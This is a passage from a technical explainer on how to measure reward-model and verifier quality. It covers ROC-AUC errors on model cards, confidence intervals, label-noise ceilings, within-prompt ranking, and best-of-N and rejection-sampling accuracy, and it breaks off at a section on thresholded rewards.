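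*ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) proves that for a 0/1 predictor, the area under the ROC curve, with ties counted as half, is always the average of sensitivity and specificity. Muschelli also calculated the area in several statistics packages on 169 cases, with a sensitivity of 0.588 and a specificity of 0.619. Most packages returned the average, 0.604. One Stata command returned the product, 0.364, because it gave no credit for ties.

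According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score*, a widely used Python function, takes probabilities or unthresholded decision values. But it also accepts 0/1 predictions, and Muschelli got 0.604 from scikit-learn's ROC functions too. The result looks like any other ROC-AUC, so a reader can often tell that 0/1 predictions were used only by comparing it with the other metrics.

A public reward model on Hugging Face probably contains this error. The model card for *RewardModel_RobertaBase*, a fine-tuned version of the small language model RoBERTa, gives an F1 of 0.7921, a ROC-AUC of 0.7917 and an accuracy of 0.7897. Training lasted three epochs. The card does not describe the data or how the developer computed the metrics.

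The near-equality is suspicious because a correct ROC-AUC is normally higher than balanced accuracy. ROC-AUC also reflects the ranking among accepted answers and among rejected ones, which is usually somewhat informative. For a balanced test set with normally distributed logits, an accuracy of 0.79 corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.87. But the two numbers can coincide by chance, so their similarity alone does not prove an error.

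The other figures on the card strengthen the suspicion. Suppose the test set had 252 answers and the classifier had a separate output for each of the two labels, each with its own threshold. Suppose the evaluation script pooled all 504 predictions to calculate F1 and ROC-AUC, but counted an answer as accurate only if both of its predictions were right. The final epoch's figures then match 199 answers given only the correct label, 52 given only the wrong label and one given both. This makes 200 true positives, 53 false positives, 52 false negatives and 199 true negatives. F1 is 400/505, ROC-AUC calculated from the thresholded predictions is 399/504 and accuracy is 199/252, which all agree with the card to four decimal places. The figures for the other two epochs fit the same set-up.

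On another *RewardModel_RobertaBase* card, all three metrics are 0.925, as they must be if every answer gets exactly one of two labels and the script uses verdicts. On a third card of that name, F1 and accuracy are both 0.9722 and ROC-AUC is 0.9792, which fits verdicts on three labels. That card still contains an automatically generated note from the training software advising the developer to proofread it.

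RajuEEE's *RewardModel_RobertaBase_GPT_Data* is the clearest case of a ROC-AUC that seems to have been calculated from verdicts rather than scores. After one epoch, F1 and accuracy are 0 and ROC-AUC is exactly 0.5. Verdicts give a ROC-AUC of 0.5 if the classifier accepts nothing, because the true positive rate is then 0 and the true negative rate is 1. Real scores would be unlikely to give exactly 0.5. After the second epoch, accuracy is 0.3036 and ROC-AUC is 0.6518, the average of 0.3036 and 1.

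If this explanation is right, the cards' ROC-AUC figures don't measure how the models rank answers that got the same verdict. The models may rank answers better than the figures suggest, but to check, somebody would have to run the models again and keep the scores.

### How precise are the figures?

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. For an accuracy of $a$ on $n$ independent answers, the standard error is

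$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 0.80 on 500 answers has a standard error of 0.018, so its 95% interval extends about 3.5 percentage points either way. If the accuracy on the RoBERTa card was measured on 252 answers, its interval extends about 5 points either way, and the improvement from 0.7817 in the second epoch to 0.7897 in the third is two more correct answers.

Answers to the same prompt are not independent. Suppose the 500 answers come from 50 prompts with ten answers each, and correct classifications have a correlation of 0.3 within a prompt. The variance of the accuracy estimate is then 3.7 times as large, and the interval widens from ±3.5 to ±6.7 points.

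Comparing two reward models on the same answers is more precise than testing each on its own set, since both tend to fail on the same difficult answers. Suppose the first model gets 400 of 500 answers right and the second gets 410. If exactly one model is right on 30 of the answers, the second is right on 20 of those and the first on 10. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about $\sqrt{30}/500$, or 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for separate test sets. Even on a shared test set, the two-point lead is barely distinguishable from chance.

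The number of pairs overstates the precision of a ROC-AUC estimate. With 100 good and 900 bad answers there are 90,000 pairs, but each good answer is in 900 of them, so scoring one good answer too low can put most of its pairs in the wrong order. Bamber's variance formula has separate terms for pairs that share a good answer and pairs that share a bad one. With normally distributed logits and a ROC-AUC of 0.91, the standard error is about 0.015 for 100 good and 900 bad answers, and 0.009 for 500 of each. When good answers are rare, labelling more of them improves precision far more than labelling more bad ones.

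A developer can compute a bootstrap interval without a formula. They draw as many answers as the test set contains, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They compute ROC-AUC on this new set, repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In Muschelli's example of 169 cases, the Stata command that ignored ties gave a bootstrap standard error of 0.045 and an interval from about 0.28 to 0.45. The same method works for F1. When several answers share a prompt, the developer should draw whole prompts with all their answers, because drawing single answers makes the interval too narrow.

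A weak signal can be easier to detect with ROC-AUC than with accuracy. *Factors Influencing the Statistical Power of Complex Data Analysis Protocols*, a study of gene-expression data, notes that the share of misclassifications has less statistical power, and that testing whether ROC-AUC differs from 0.5 is equivalent to the Wilcoxon rank test. If a classifier gives good answers an average score of 0.12 and bad answers an average of 0.08, its scores may never cross a threshold of 0.5, and accuracy then won't show that it has learned anything.

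These intervals account only for sampling error. They do not correct for the upward bias from choosing a checkpoint on the same answers, and choosing a threshold on them has a similar effect. With 20 good answers in the set, each one changes recall by five percentage points, so a threshold tuned for F1 partly fits chance features of those 20 answers. The developer should therefore choose both the checkpoint and the threshold before using the test set.

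### Ceilings from disagreement among labellers

Even a perfect classifier cannot match labels that are wrong. If a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a classifier with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With 10% wrong labels, a perfect classifier measures 0.90, and one that is right 80% of the time measures 0.74.

If labellers' errors are independent, a perfect reward model's accuracy is higher than the rate at which two labellers agree, which people sometimes take as the ceiling. Two labellers who each have an error rate of $e$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$. The 63% agreement in Anthropic's preference data corresponds to an error rate of about 25%, so a perfect reward model would match about 75% of the labels. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on such older preference test sets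 at 60 to 70%, but several of the best reward models in their paper averaged 74 to 75% over four older sets. That average includes easier data, so it does not show that any model passed the ceiling on the noisiest sets, but it is a reason not to treat the agreement rate as a hard limit.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports a rare measurement of how often annotators agree on labels for single answers. Three annotators judged whether each answer was correct. They were unanimous 61% of the time at first and 75% after the researchers improved the instructions. If the annotators erred independently and at equal rates, each mislabelled about 15% of answers before the change and 9% after it. A perfect classifier would then match a single annotator's labels 85% of the time before the change and 91% after it. It would match the majority vote of three about 94% and 98% of the time. Better instructions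 and more labellers per answer can therefore raise a reward model's measured accuracy even when the model has not changed.

Discussion can raise agreement too, but agreement then no longer measures the error rate. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports and agreed 63% of the time at first, then about 85% after discussing the disputed cases. Some annotators may have corrected mistakes, and others may have given way to a confident colleague.

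A very common label inflates agreement between judges, just as it inflates accuracy. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged whether legal answers were faithful to their sources, and pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time. But 86% of the answers had the label "fully supported", so judges assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 74% of the time or slightly more. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible improvement over chance. Here it is between 0.35 and 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement.

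When good answers are rare, a small rate of labeling errors also lowers the highest achievable F1 and ROC-AUC much more than the highest achievable accuracy. Suppose 5% of the labels in each class are wrong. With 100 good and 900 bad answers, 95 good answers and 45 bad ones are labeled good, so about a third of the good labels are wrong. The table gives the results for a classifier that perfectly separates truly good answers from truly bad ones but cannot predict which labels are wrong.

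| Ceiling with 5% wrong labels | 100 good, 900 bad | 500 good, 500 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.84 | 0.95 |

A developer who gets a ROC-AUC of 0.82 on the first test set might spend weeks improving the classifier, even though checking the 140 good labels by hand would help more.

All these calculations assume that errors are random, so a classifier that has learned a bias shared by the labellers can exceed the ceiling. *TamilEOT* (2026), on detecting when a telephone speaker has finished, estimates label accuracy by having one listener check 197 clips. The labels were 99.3% accurate where two sources agreed, 93.5% accurate where they did not, and 97.1% accurate overall. The paper notes that a model with measured accuracy well above 97.1% would be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. Its best model reached 86.13%, so label errors were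 not the main limit on its accuracy. The listener also made three mistakes, which were found because all seven labellers disagreed with them.

Another error is to estimate a ceiling from the same labels used for testing, which makes the ceiling too high. Suppose annotators are evenly split on whether an answer is good, and three of them label it. The majority label matches those three labels 75% of the time on average, because it was derived from them. It would match a new annotator's label only 50% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier. If a classifier still scores above the ceiling, the paper's rule is to look for a bad estimate, leaked test labels or a mismatch between the two procedures, and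 not to claim superhuman performance.

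## Does a high ROC-AUC mean that answers to the same prompt are ranked correctly?

A reward model can have a high ROC-AUC and still be unable to tell good answers to a prompt from bad ones. Pooled ROC-AUC compares good and bad answers across all prompts, and in a typical test set nearly all of these pairs are answers to different prompts. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and so does reinforcement learning that subtracts the average reward of a group of answers.

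### A high figure that is no help, and a lower one that is

Take the earlier example of an easy prompt with nine good answers out of ten and a hard prompt with one. A classifier that sees only the prompt gives every easy answer 0.9 and every hard one 0.1. With 10 good and 10 bad answers, there are 100 pairs:

| Good answer from | Bad answer from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | Hard prompt | 81 | good answer wins | 81 |
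| Easy prompt | Easy prompt | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| Hard prompt | Hard prompt | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| Hard prompt | Easy prompt | 1 | bad answer wins | 0 |

The pooled ROC-AUC is 0.90. But every pair of answers to the same prompt is tied, so the within-prompt ROC-AUC is 0.5, and best-of-10 does no better than a single answer from the policy.

The classifier can do even worse. Suppose it gives 0.95 to the one bad answer to the easy prompt and 0.05 to the one good answer to the hard prompt. Best-of-10 then picks a bad answer to both prompts. The classifier still ranks the 81 pairs in the top row correctly, so its pooled ROC-AUC is 0.81, which many developers would accept.

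Pooled ROC-AUC can also be well below 1.0 when the answers to every prompt are ranked correctly. Suppose one prompt has a good answer with a score of 0.9 and a bad one with 0.6, and another prompt has a good answer with 0.5 and a bad one with 0.2. The good answer scores higher within each prompt, so the within-prompt ROC-AUC is 1.0 and best-of-2 always picks the good answer. Pooled ROC-AUC is only 0.75, because the second prompt's good answer (0.5) scores below the first prompt's bad answer (0.6).

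Pooled ROC-AUC is still the more relevant measure for a system that compares answers across prompts, for example by accepting every answer above a fixed threshold. In the first example, a threshold of 0.5 accepts the ten answers to the easy prompt, nine of which are good. That may be useful for filtering training data, although it rejects the only good answer to the hard prompt. In the second example, no threshold separates good answers from bad ones.

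### How few pairs come from the same prompt

Let prompt $q$ have $g_q$ good and $b_q$ bad answers, and let $G$ and $B$ be the totals over all prompts. Pooled ROC-AUC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUC}_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{different}}, \qquad w = \frac{\sum_q g_q b_q}{G\,B}$$

Here $\text{AUC}_{\text{same}}$ is the share of same-prompt pairs in which the good answer scores higher, counting ties as half, and $\text{AUC}_{\text{different}}$ is the same share for pairs from different prompts. For the prompt-only classifier, 18 of the 100 pairs are same-prompt pairs, so the overall AUC is $0.18 \times 0.5 + 0.82 \times 81/82 = 0.90$. In the four-answer example, it is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

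If every prompt has the same number of answers, the weight $w$ is at most one divided by the number of prompts, and it reaches that limit only when all prompts are equally hard. A test set with 448 prompts therefore has at most 0.22% of its pairs within prompts. If a classifier went from random to perfect ordering within every prompt and nothing else changed, pooled ROC-AUC would rise by only about 0.001. In practice, a classifier that gets better at judging answers also improves on pairs from different prompts, so pooled and within-prompt ROC-AUC often rise together. But a high pooled ROC-AUC alone doesn't show that the classifier ranks answers to the same prompt correctly.

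A classifier can get a high pooled ROC-AUC largely by recognising which prompts are difficult. Suppose the policy's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100% over many prompts. A classifier that scores every answer with its prompt's success rate, ignoring the answer itself, then has a pooled ROC-AUC of 5/6, or 0.83. If most prompts are either very easy or very hard, the figure is higher still. A developer can check for this by replacing each score with the average score for its prompt and computing pooled ROC-AUC again. If the figure hardly changes, the classifier's scores probably depend mostly on the prompt. Training with binary cross-entropy encourages this, as the comparison of good/bad labels with pairs showed.

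### Computing ROC-AUC within prompts

To compute within-prompt ROC-AUC, a developer groups the answers by prompt, calculates ROC-AUC for each group and averages the results. Online advertising has used this method for years, because an advertising system also has to choose among candidates for one user at a time. In *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2017) wrote that they were confused when models with a better pooled ROC-AUC in tests did worse in production. They traced the problem to differences between users and between ad positions. Some users, for example, never click on any ad. Their solution, called group AUC, was to compute ROC-AUC separately for each combination of user and position. *MAC* (2026), a benchmark for predicting which ad clicks lead to purchases, reports that per-user ROC-AUC follows live results more closely than pooled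 ROC-AUC and is the main criterion in a production system.

The average can weight prompts in different ways. *MMBee* (2024), on recommendations for live streaming, reports both an average in which every user counts equally and one weighted by how many items each user saw. Weighting by the number of pairs gives $\text{AUC}_{\text{same}}$ in the formula above. Suppose a classifier ranks all 25 pairs correctly for a prompt with five good and five bad answers. For another prompt with one good and nine bad answers, it ranks the good answer above only three of the bad ones. The equal-weight average is 0.67, but the pair-weighted average is 28/34, or 0.82, because an even mix of good and bad answers gives more pairs. Equal weights suit best-of-N better, since the system returns one answer to each prompt however many pairs it has. Pair weights usually give a less noisy estimate.

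If all the answers to a prompt have the same label, there are no pairs of a good and a bad answer to compare, so ROC-AUC is undefined. Researchers usually leave such prompts out, as Zhu and colleagues did with their groups. *AliExpress Learning-To-Rank* (2020), on product search, likewise leaves out result pages from which nobody bought anything. Filling in 0.5 or 1 would make the average depend on how many such prompts there are. Leaving them out doesn't distort a comparison of reward models for best-of-N, because every choice among those answers gives the same result. But developers should report how many prompts they dropped, because if 80% of prompts have answers with only one label, even a perfect ranking can affect results only on the other 20%.

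The number of prompts that drop out also depends on how many answers each one has. If the policy answers a prompt correctly 90% of the time, two answers include one of each label only 18% of the time. The chance of getting both labels rises to 34% with four answers, 81% with 16, and 99.9% with 64. With few answers per prompt, the prompts that remain are therefore mostly of medium difficulty, and the figure may not hold for very easy or very hard ones. Few answers also make the estimate noisy. With one good and one bad answer, a prompt's ROC-AUC is either 0 or 1 unless they tie. If the true value is 0.7, the average over 200 such prompts has a standard error of about 0.03.

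Ranking accuracy within a prompt cannot be computed when each prompt has only one answer, as with most reactions from chatbot users. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on such data, then used it in policy training to choose the best of four answers to the same prompt, a comparison that the hearts could not test. They also had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but this is still strong evidence that the score can rank models. Because every version answered the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty cannot explain the result. However, a reward model that only recognised a warmer overall tone could pass this test, and it would be of little use for choosing among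 four equally warm answers. To test directly whether a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt correctly, a developer has to generate several answers to each prompt and pay people to label them.

### Studies that report ranking and selection together

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* reports both pooled ROC-AUC and best-of-N accuracy for the same verifiers, and the two metrics often rank the verifiers differently. In one experiment, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B generated 64 solutions to each of 448 AIME problems. A verifier that was a small network and took the hidden state at the end of each answer as input had a ROC-AUC of 0.953, and a larger one with a full transformer layer had 0.956. When choosing among the 64 solutions, the small network picked a correct one for 52.2% of the problems and the larger verifier for 45.5%. These figures are averages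 over five training runs, and the gap is unlikely to be chance because the selection results varied by about one percentage point between runs.

The paper does not report within-prompt ROC-AUC, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from poorer ranking of answers to the same problem. Best-of-64 also depends mainly on the highest scores, so a few wrong answers with very high scores can hurt the result more than many mistakes lower down.

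The effect of weighted voting in the same paper is easier to explain. After adding up the probabilities for each final answer, this version of the vote divides them by the total for that problem, so that the scores of the different final answers sum to 1. The division leaves the order within a problem unchanged, but removes most of the information about difficulty. If four solutions to a hard problem all end differently and have probabilities of 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, their new scores are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With four solutions per problem, the small network's results were as follows:

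| Test set | ROC-AUC alone | ROC-AUC with voting | Best-of-4 alone | Best-of-4 with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.879 | 0.793 | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 0.902 | 0.849 | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| AMC12 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| AIME | 0.946 | 0.862 | 37.7% | 38.5% |
| Omni-MATH | 0.884 | 0.825 | 28.9% | 29.1% |

Voting lowered pooled ROC-AUC by 0.05 to 0.09 on every test set, while selection improved slightly or stayed the same. A developer who relied on ROC-AUC would have dropped the voting. With 64 solutions per problem, voting raised accuracy on three of the test sets but lowered it on Omni-MATH and on AIME, where it fell from 49.0% to 47.9%.

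Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) measured ranking within questions directly in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. They drew 30 answers to each question, had nine language models rate their own answers in four ways, and used the ratings as weights in a majority vote. To measure what they call within-question discrimination, they paired each correct answer with each incorrect answer to the same question and calculated the share of pairs in which the correct one had the higher rating. This is the pair-weighted figure described above, except that the published formula gives no credit for ties.

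Asking the model for a plain 0 or 1 gave the lowest calibration error of the four methods, 0.005, but scored the correct answer higher in only 52.2% of the pairs within questions. A vote among ten answers weighted by these ratings was as accurate as an ordinary vote among about 11. Using the probability that the model assigned to the output "1" gave a higher calibration error, 0.030, but scored the correct answer higher in 62.3% of the pairs, and ten answers weighted by it did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones. Ranking the four methods by discrimination within questions gave the same order as ranking them by how many answers they saved, while ranking them by calibration error or Brier score did not. However, four methods are a small sample, and two of them had nearly equal savings. The experiment compares within-question ranking with measures of calibration, not with pooled ROC-AUC, though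 a score that reflects only the difficulty of the question can do well on both calibration measures and pooled ROC-AUC.

### Errors that cluster by task

An average over prompts can also hide differences in a verifier's error rate from one prompt to another. The clearest evidence comes from checking programs rather than trained classifiers. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote a separate checking program for each of 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or fixing a software bug. The researchers ran the programs on 4,993 test cases, which included several valid solutions to most tasks, ordinary errors, and deliberate attempts to fool the checker. For the 19 models in the main comparison, the average true positive rate ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and the true negative rate from 79.2% to 96.3%.

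Most of the valid solutions that failed were rejected by programs that rejected everything. In records for nine of the models, these programs caused between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a separate set of programs under four conditions. Between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected every case, and these caused 93.3% to 95.5% of the false rejections. If the tasks have similar numbers of valid solutions, the remaining programs wrongly rejected only about 3% of them. In that case, few individual tasks have a true positive rate near the overall figure of roughly two thirds, because the programs accept nearly all valid solutions on most tasks and none on about a third.

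A single mistaken rule can prevent a program from ranking answers to the same task. One program for a banking task had a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query about past disputes, so it rejected all nine valid solutions, which included that query. When a program gives every answer to a task the same verdict, its within-task ROC-AUC is 0.5, and using it as a reward would give the policy no training signal on that task.

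A trained classifier gives graded scores and shares its weights across all prompts, so it will probably fail less abruptly, and these percentages don't apply to it. Its errors can still cluster, for instance on prompts in a language that was rare in training, so the spread of within-prompt results matters as well as their average. An average of 0.80 could mean 0.80 for every prompt, or perfect ranking for 60% of prompts and random ranking for the rest. Finding out which prompts are failing helps only in the second case.

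### Splitting by prompt and by time

Both kinds of ROC-AUC are too high if the classifier has seen the test prompts during training. Suppose a dataset has 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a developer holds out a random tenth of all the solutions. Each held-out solution then has about 90 others to the same problem in the training set. The classifier can learn from these how often the policy solves that problem, which raises pooled ROC-AUC. It can also learn that solutions to that problem ending in 42 are correct, which raises within-prompt ROC-AUC too. Neither helps with a new problem. Keeping all the answers to a prompt on the same side of the split prevents both leaks.

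*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* did this with 224 training problems and 64 validation problems, with 64 solutions per problem, and tested the verifiers on separate benchmarks. The training problems came from DeepMath-103K, a collection whose makers had removed problems that also appear in those benchmarks. Checking for overlap is necessary because two prompts can be worded differently and still be the same question. A developer can look for near-duplicates by comparing shared word sequences or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), group very similar prompts, and keep each group on one side of the split.

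Even if these problems are removed from the verifier's training set, the text used to pretrain its underlying language model may still include them. The AIME problems in the paper date from 1983 to 2024, and solutions to old competition problems are easy to find online. Newer problems are less likely to appear in the pretraining text, but the paper used the full range because the 2024 and 2025 competitions have only 60 problems in total, too few for reliable results.

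Splitting by time means training on earlier data and testing on later data, which keeps conditions that held only during data collection from inflating the results. Suppose a chatbot's logs cover a month in which the company tested a more effusive version, and users gave that version more hearts. With a random split, the classifier can learn to recognise that version's style, which raises its results on held-out answers from the same month. The advantage disappears once the company withdraws the version. At Taobao, Zhu and colleagues trained new models daily because conditions changed from day to day, and they tracked both pooled and group AUC over a week.

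Even later data may not match the conditions after a new reward model goes into use. *AliExpress Learning-To-Rank* distinguishes group AUC measured on customers' reactions to the old order of products from group AUC measured after a new model has changed the order, since customers may react differently to the new list. Reactions to a chatbot could shift in a similar way, because a user's response to the latest message depends partly on the earlier ones, which a newly trained policy will also have written.

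Data split by time still needs to be split by prompt, because users repeat questions. When a prompt occurs in both periods, the developer should delete it from the training data, since deleting it from the test data would remove the most common questions from the test set.

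## What does the ROC curve predict when the reward model chooses among samples?

How often best-of-N picks a good answer to a prompt depends on the shape of the ROC curve for that prompt, which the ROC-AUC alone doesn't determine. When N is large, it depends almost entirely on the answers with the highest scores. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) derives exact formulas for best-of-N and rejection sampling, which apply to one prompt at a time. In this section, $\pi$ is the share of the policy's answers to the prompt that are good, and $T$ and $F$ are the true and false positive rates among those answers.

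### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws answers until one reaches the threshold. Each draw has a probability of $T\pi$ of being a good answer that passes, and a probability of $F(1-\pi)$ of being a bad answer that passes. The answer that the system returns is therefore good with probability

$$\frac{T\pi}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}$$

This is the classifier's precision on that prompt. The average number of draws is one divided by the denominator. If 10% of the answers are good and the true and false positive rates are 0.60 and 0.05, as in the earlier example with 1,000 answers, rejection sampling raises accuracy from 10% to 57% and takes 9.5 draws on average.

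The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because filtering multiplies the odds of a good answer by $T/F$. This ratio is 12 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become 12 to 9. On the ROC curve, $T/F$ is the slope of the line from the origin to the point for that threshold. If the curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right, a stricter threshold never reduces this slope, so the returned answers get better or stay equally good, but the system needs more draws.

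### Best-of-N

With two samples, both are good with probability $\pi^2$, and one is good and the other bad with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$. In the mixed case, the good answer wins with a probability equal to the prompt's ROC-AUC. Subtracting the accuracy of a single sample, $\pi$, gives the gain:

$$\pi^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi)\,\text{AUC} - \pi = \pi(1-\pi)(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$$

Choosing samples by random scores doesn't improve accuracy. Even a perfect reward model improves it by only $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is at most 25 percentage points and less than 5 if the policy is already right 95% of the time.

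For larger N, it is easier to calculate how often best-of-N fails. It returns a bad answer when a bad answer outscores the other $N-1$ samples. Any of the N samples could be that answer, and each is bad with probability $1-\pi$. Let $F$ be the share of all bad answers that score higher than it. For a randomly drawn bad answer, $F$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Another sample scores lower with probability

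$$\psi(F) = (1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi\,(1-T(F))$$

where $T(F)$ is the height of the ROC curve at $F$. All the other samples score lower with probability $\psi(F)^{N-1}$. Averaging over $F$ gives the accuracy of best-of-N:

$$1 - (1-\pi)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF$$

As N grows, $\psi(F)^{N-1}$ becomes tiny unless $F$ is close to 0, so only the left end of the curve matters. If the curve starts with a vertical rise, some good answers outscore every bad one, and accuracy tends to 100%. If it starts at the origin with a slope of $T'(0)$, accuracy tends to

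$$\frac{T'(0)\,\pi}{T'(0)\,\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

The ROC curve's slope at the origin is the share of good answers that get the very highest scores, divided by the share of bad answers that do. Rejection sampling approaches the same limit as its threshold rises.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that, for a concave curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N with the same average number of samples. Rejection sampling draws answers until one's score reaches a threshold, whereas best-of-N always draws N. However, developers can control how much compute rejection sampling uses only indirectly, through the threshold, and it is hard to run in parallel.

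### Two curves with the same ROC-AUC

Suppose 20% of the policy's answers to a prompt are good, and two reward models have the following ROC curves:

- Curve A rises vertically to 0.6, then runs straight to the top right corner. This means that 60% of the good answers outscore every bad answer, while the other 40% are randomly mixed with the bad ones.
- Curve B runs straight from the origin to the point (0.4, 1), then stays flat. This means that 60% of the bad answers score below every good answer, while the other 40% are randomly mixed with the good ones.

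The area under both curves is 0.80. Their best-of-N accuracies are as follows:

| Samples | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| 4 | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| 8 | 67.3% | 38.4% |
| 16 | 88.2% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 98.5% | 38.5% |

With reward model A, 12% of all samples are good answers that no bad answer can beat. As more samples are drawn, it becomes almost certain that one of these is among them, so accuracy tends to 100%. With reward model B, the upper group contains 52% of all samples (20% good answers and 32% bad). Once a sample from this group is drawn, the reward model can only choose at random within the group, so accuracy cannot exceed 20/52, or 38.5%. The formula gives the same limit, because the slope of curve B at the origin is 2.5.

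ROC-AUC therefore determines the gain from two samples, but when there are many, the gain is set by the highest-scoring bad answers. A developer who plans to draw 32 samples should strongly prefer reward model A, even though its ROC-AUC is no better.

With rejection sampling, even the early gains can differ. At an average of two draws, accuracy is 30.9% with reward model A and 38.5% with reward model B. The threshold is lenient at this point and only has to remove the worst answers, and reward model B is better at that. Above an average of about 2.7 draws, accuracy is higher with reward model A, and it reaches 100% at 8.3 draws.

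### A few bad answers at the top

A small change to curve A can sharply lower accuracy when the reward model chooses among many samples. Suppose 1% of the bad answers outscore every good answer, and the ranking is otherwise unchanged. ROC-AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.79 and best-of-2 accuracy falls from 29.6% to 29.3%, differences that few developers would notice. But accuracy now peaks at 79% with 21 samples, then falls to 45% with 100 and 2% with 500, because a larger set of samples is more likely to include one of these bad answers.

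The new curve is not concave, because it starts flat and then rises. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the curve for a prompt is concave, the accuracy of best-of-N on that prompt never falls as N grows. So when answers are simply good or bad, best-of-N can overoptimise only if the curve is not concave, with some of the highest-scoring answers worse than answers with lower scores. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond about 400 solutions fits this description.

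Such answers are easy to miss in testing. If a developer labels 100 bad answers to the prompt, there is a 37% chance that none of them is in the top 1%. The estimated curve would then look like the original curve A, with a predicted limit of 100%.

### The experiments on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory using language models from the Qwen3 and Llama families both to write answers and to judge them. Each judge reasoned about an answer and then rated it from 0 to 10, and the researchers usually averaged five ratings. The judges were not fine-tuned classifiers.

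The researchers drew and scored 1,000 answers to each of a few questions from GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected. They estimated each judge's ROC curve from these answers and used the formulas to predict the accuracy of both methods. The predictions closely matched the simulated results. In one comparison the relative errors were noticeable, but the absolute errors were below one percentage point. The researchers used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the curve and to simulate the sampling, so the close match supports the formulas but doesn't show how well a curve estimated on some answers predicts results on new ones.

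On one question answered by Qwen3-1.7B, best-of-N was almost equally accurate with different judges for up to three samples. With more samples, the accuracies diverged, because the judges' ROC curves were similar near the top right corner but had different slopes at the origin.

The researchers then ran both methods on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH500, which has 500 harder problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B judged them. Rejection sampling drew at most 25 answers per problem, and a problem counted as wrong if none of them passed. Rejection sampling did better than best-of-N at the same average number of samples, but the difference disappeared as that number grew. On GSM8K, the smaller judge did as well as the larger one with few samples but worse with more.

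Accuracy with few samples therefore can't reliably predict accuracy with more. For best-of-N, Dorner and colleagues prove that if a reward model's accuracy has a limit below 100% as N grows, then for any number of samples already tested, there is another reward model with almost identical results so far whose limit is 0%, and one whose limit is 100%. The proof changes the ROC curve only in a narrow strip at the left edge. Replacing the curve with a flat line at zero across a strip of width $\delta$ changes best-of-N accuracy by at most $(1-\pi)N\delta$, which is negligible until N approaches $1/\delta$. For rejection sampling with a concave ROC curve, if accuracy is still improving, its limit can be anything from the accuracy already reached up to 100%.

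Ties between scores also affect the limit. The judges often gave the highest rating, so rejection sampling usually stopped after a few draws even at the strictest threshold. When many answers share the top score, the ROC curve starts with a straight segment, and the limit is the share of good answers among those with that score. Rounding probabilities can create the same ties in a trained classifier. If 10% of good answers and 2% of bad ones round to a probability of 1, and 20% of all answers are good, the share of good answers that best-of-N picks approaches about 56% as N grows.

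### One prompt, one policy and two kinds of answer

The theory assumes that every answer is either good or bad, so it can't describe a reward model that reliably picks correct answers but gives the dullest ones the highest scores. It also assumes that the samples are drawn independently from the same policy.

The restriction to one prompt matters most in practice. Suppose a policy answers one prompt correctly 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the ROC-AUC is 0.80 for each. Best-of-2 gains 5.4 percentage points on each prompt. If a developer puts the average success rate of 50% into the formula, the predicted gain is 15 points. To predict the average result over many prompts, the developer has to apply the formula to each prompt and then average the results.

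Real prompts differ widely in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts would include at least one correct solution for 96% of problems. The true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A pooled ROC curve can't replace separate curves for each prompt, since it also reflects differences between prompts. On SWE-bench Verified, the paper reports a ROC-AUC of 0.79 for all tasks pooled and 0.75 within tasks.

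### Thresholded rewards in reinforcement learning

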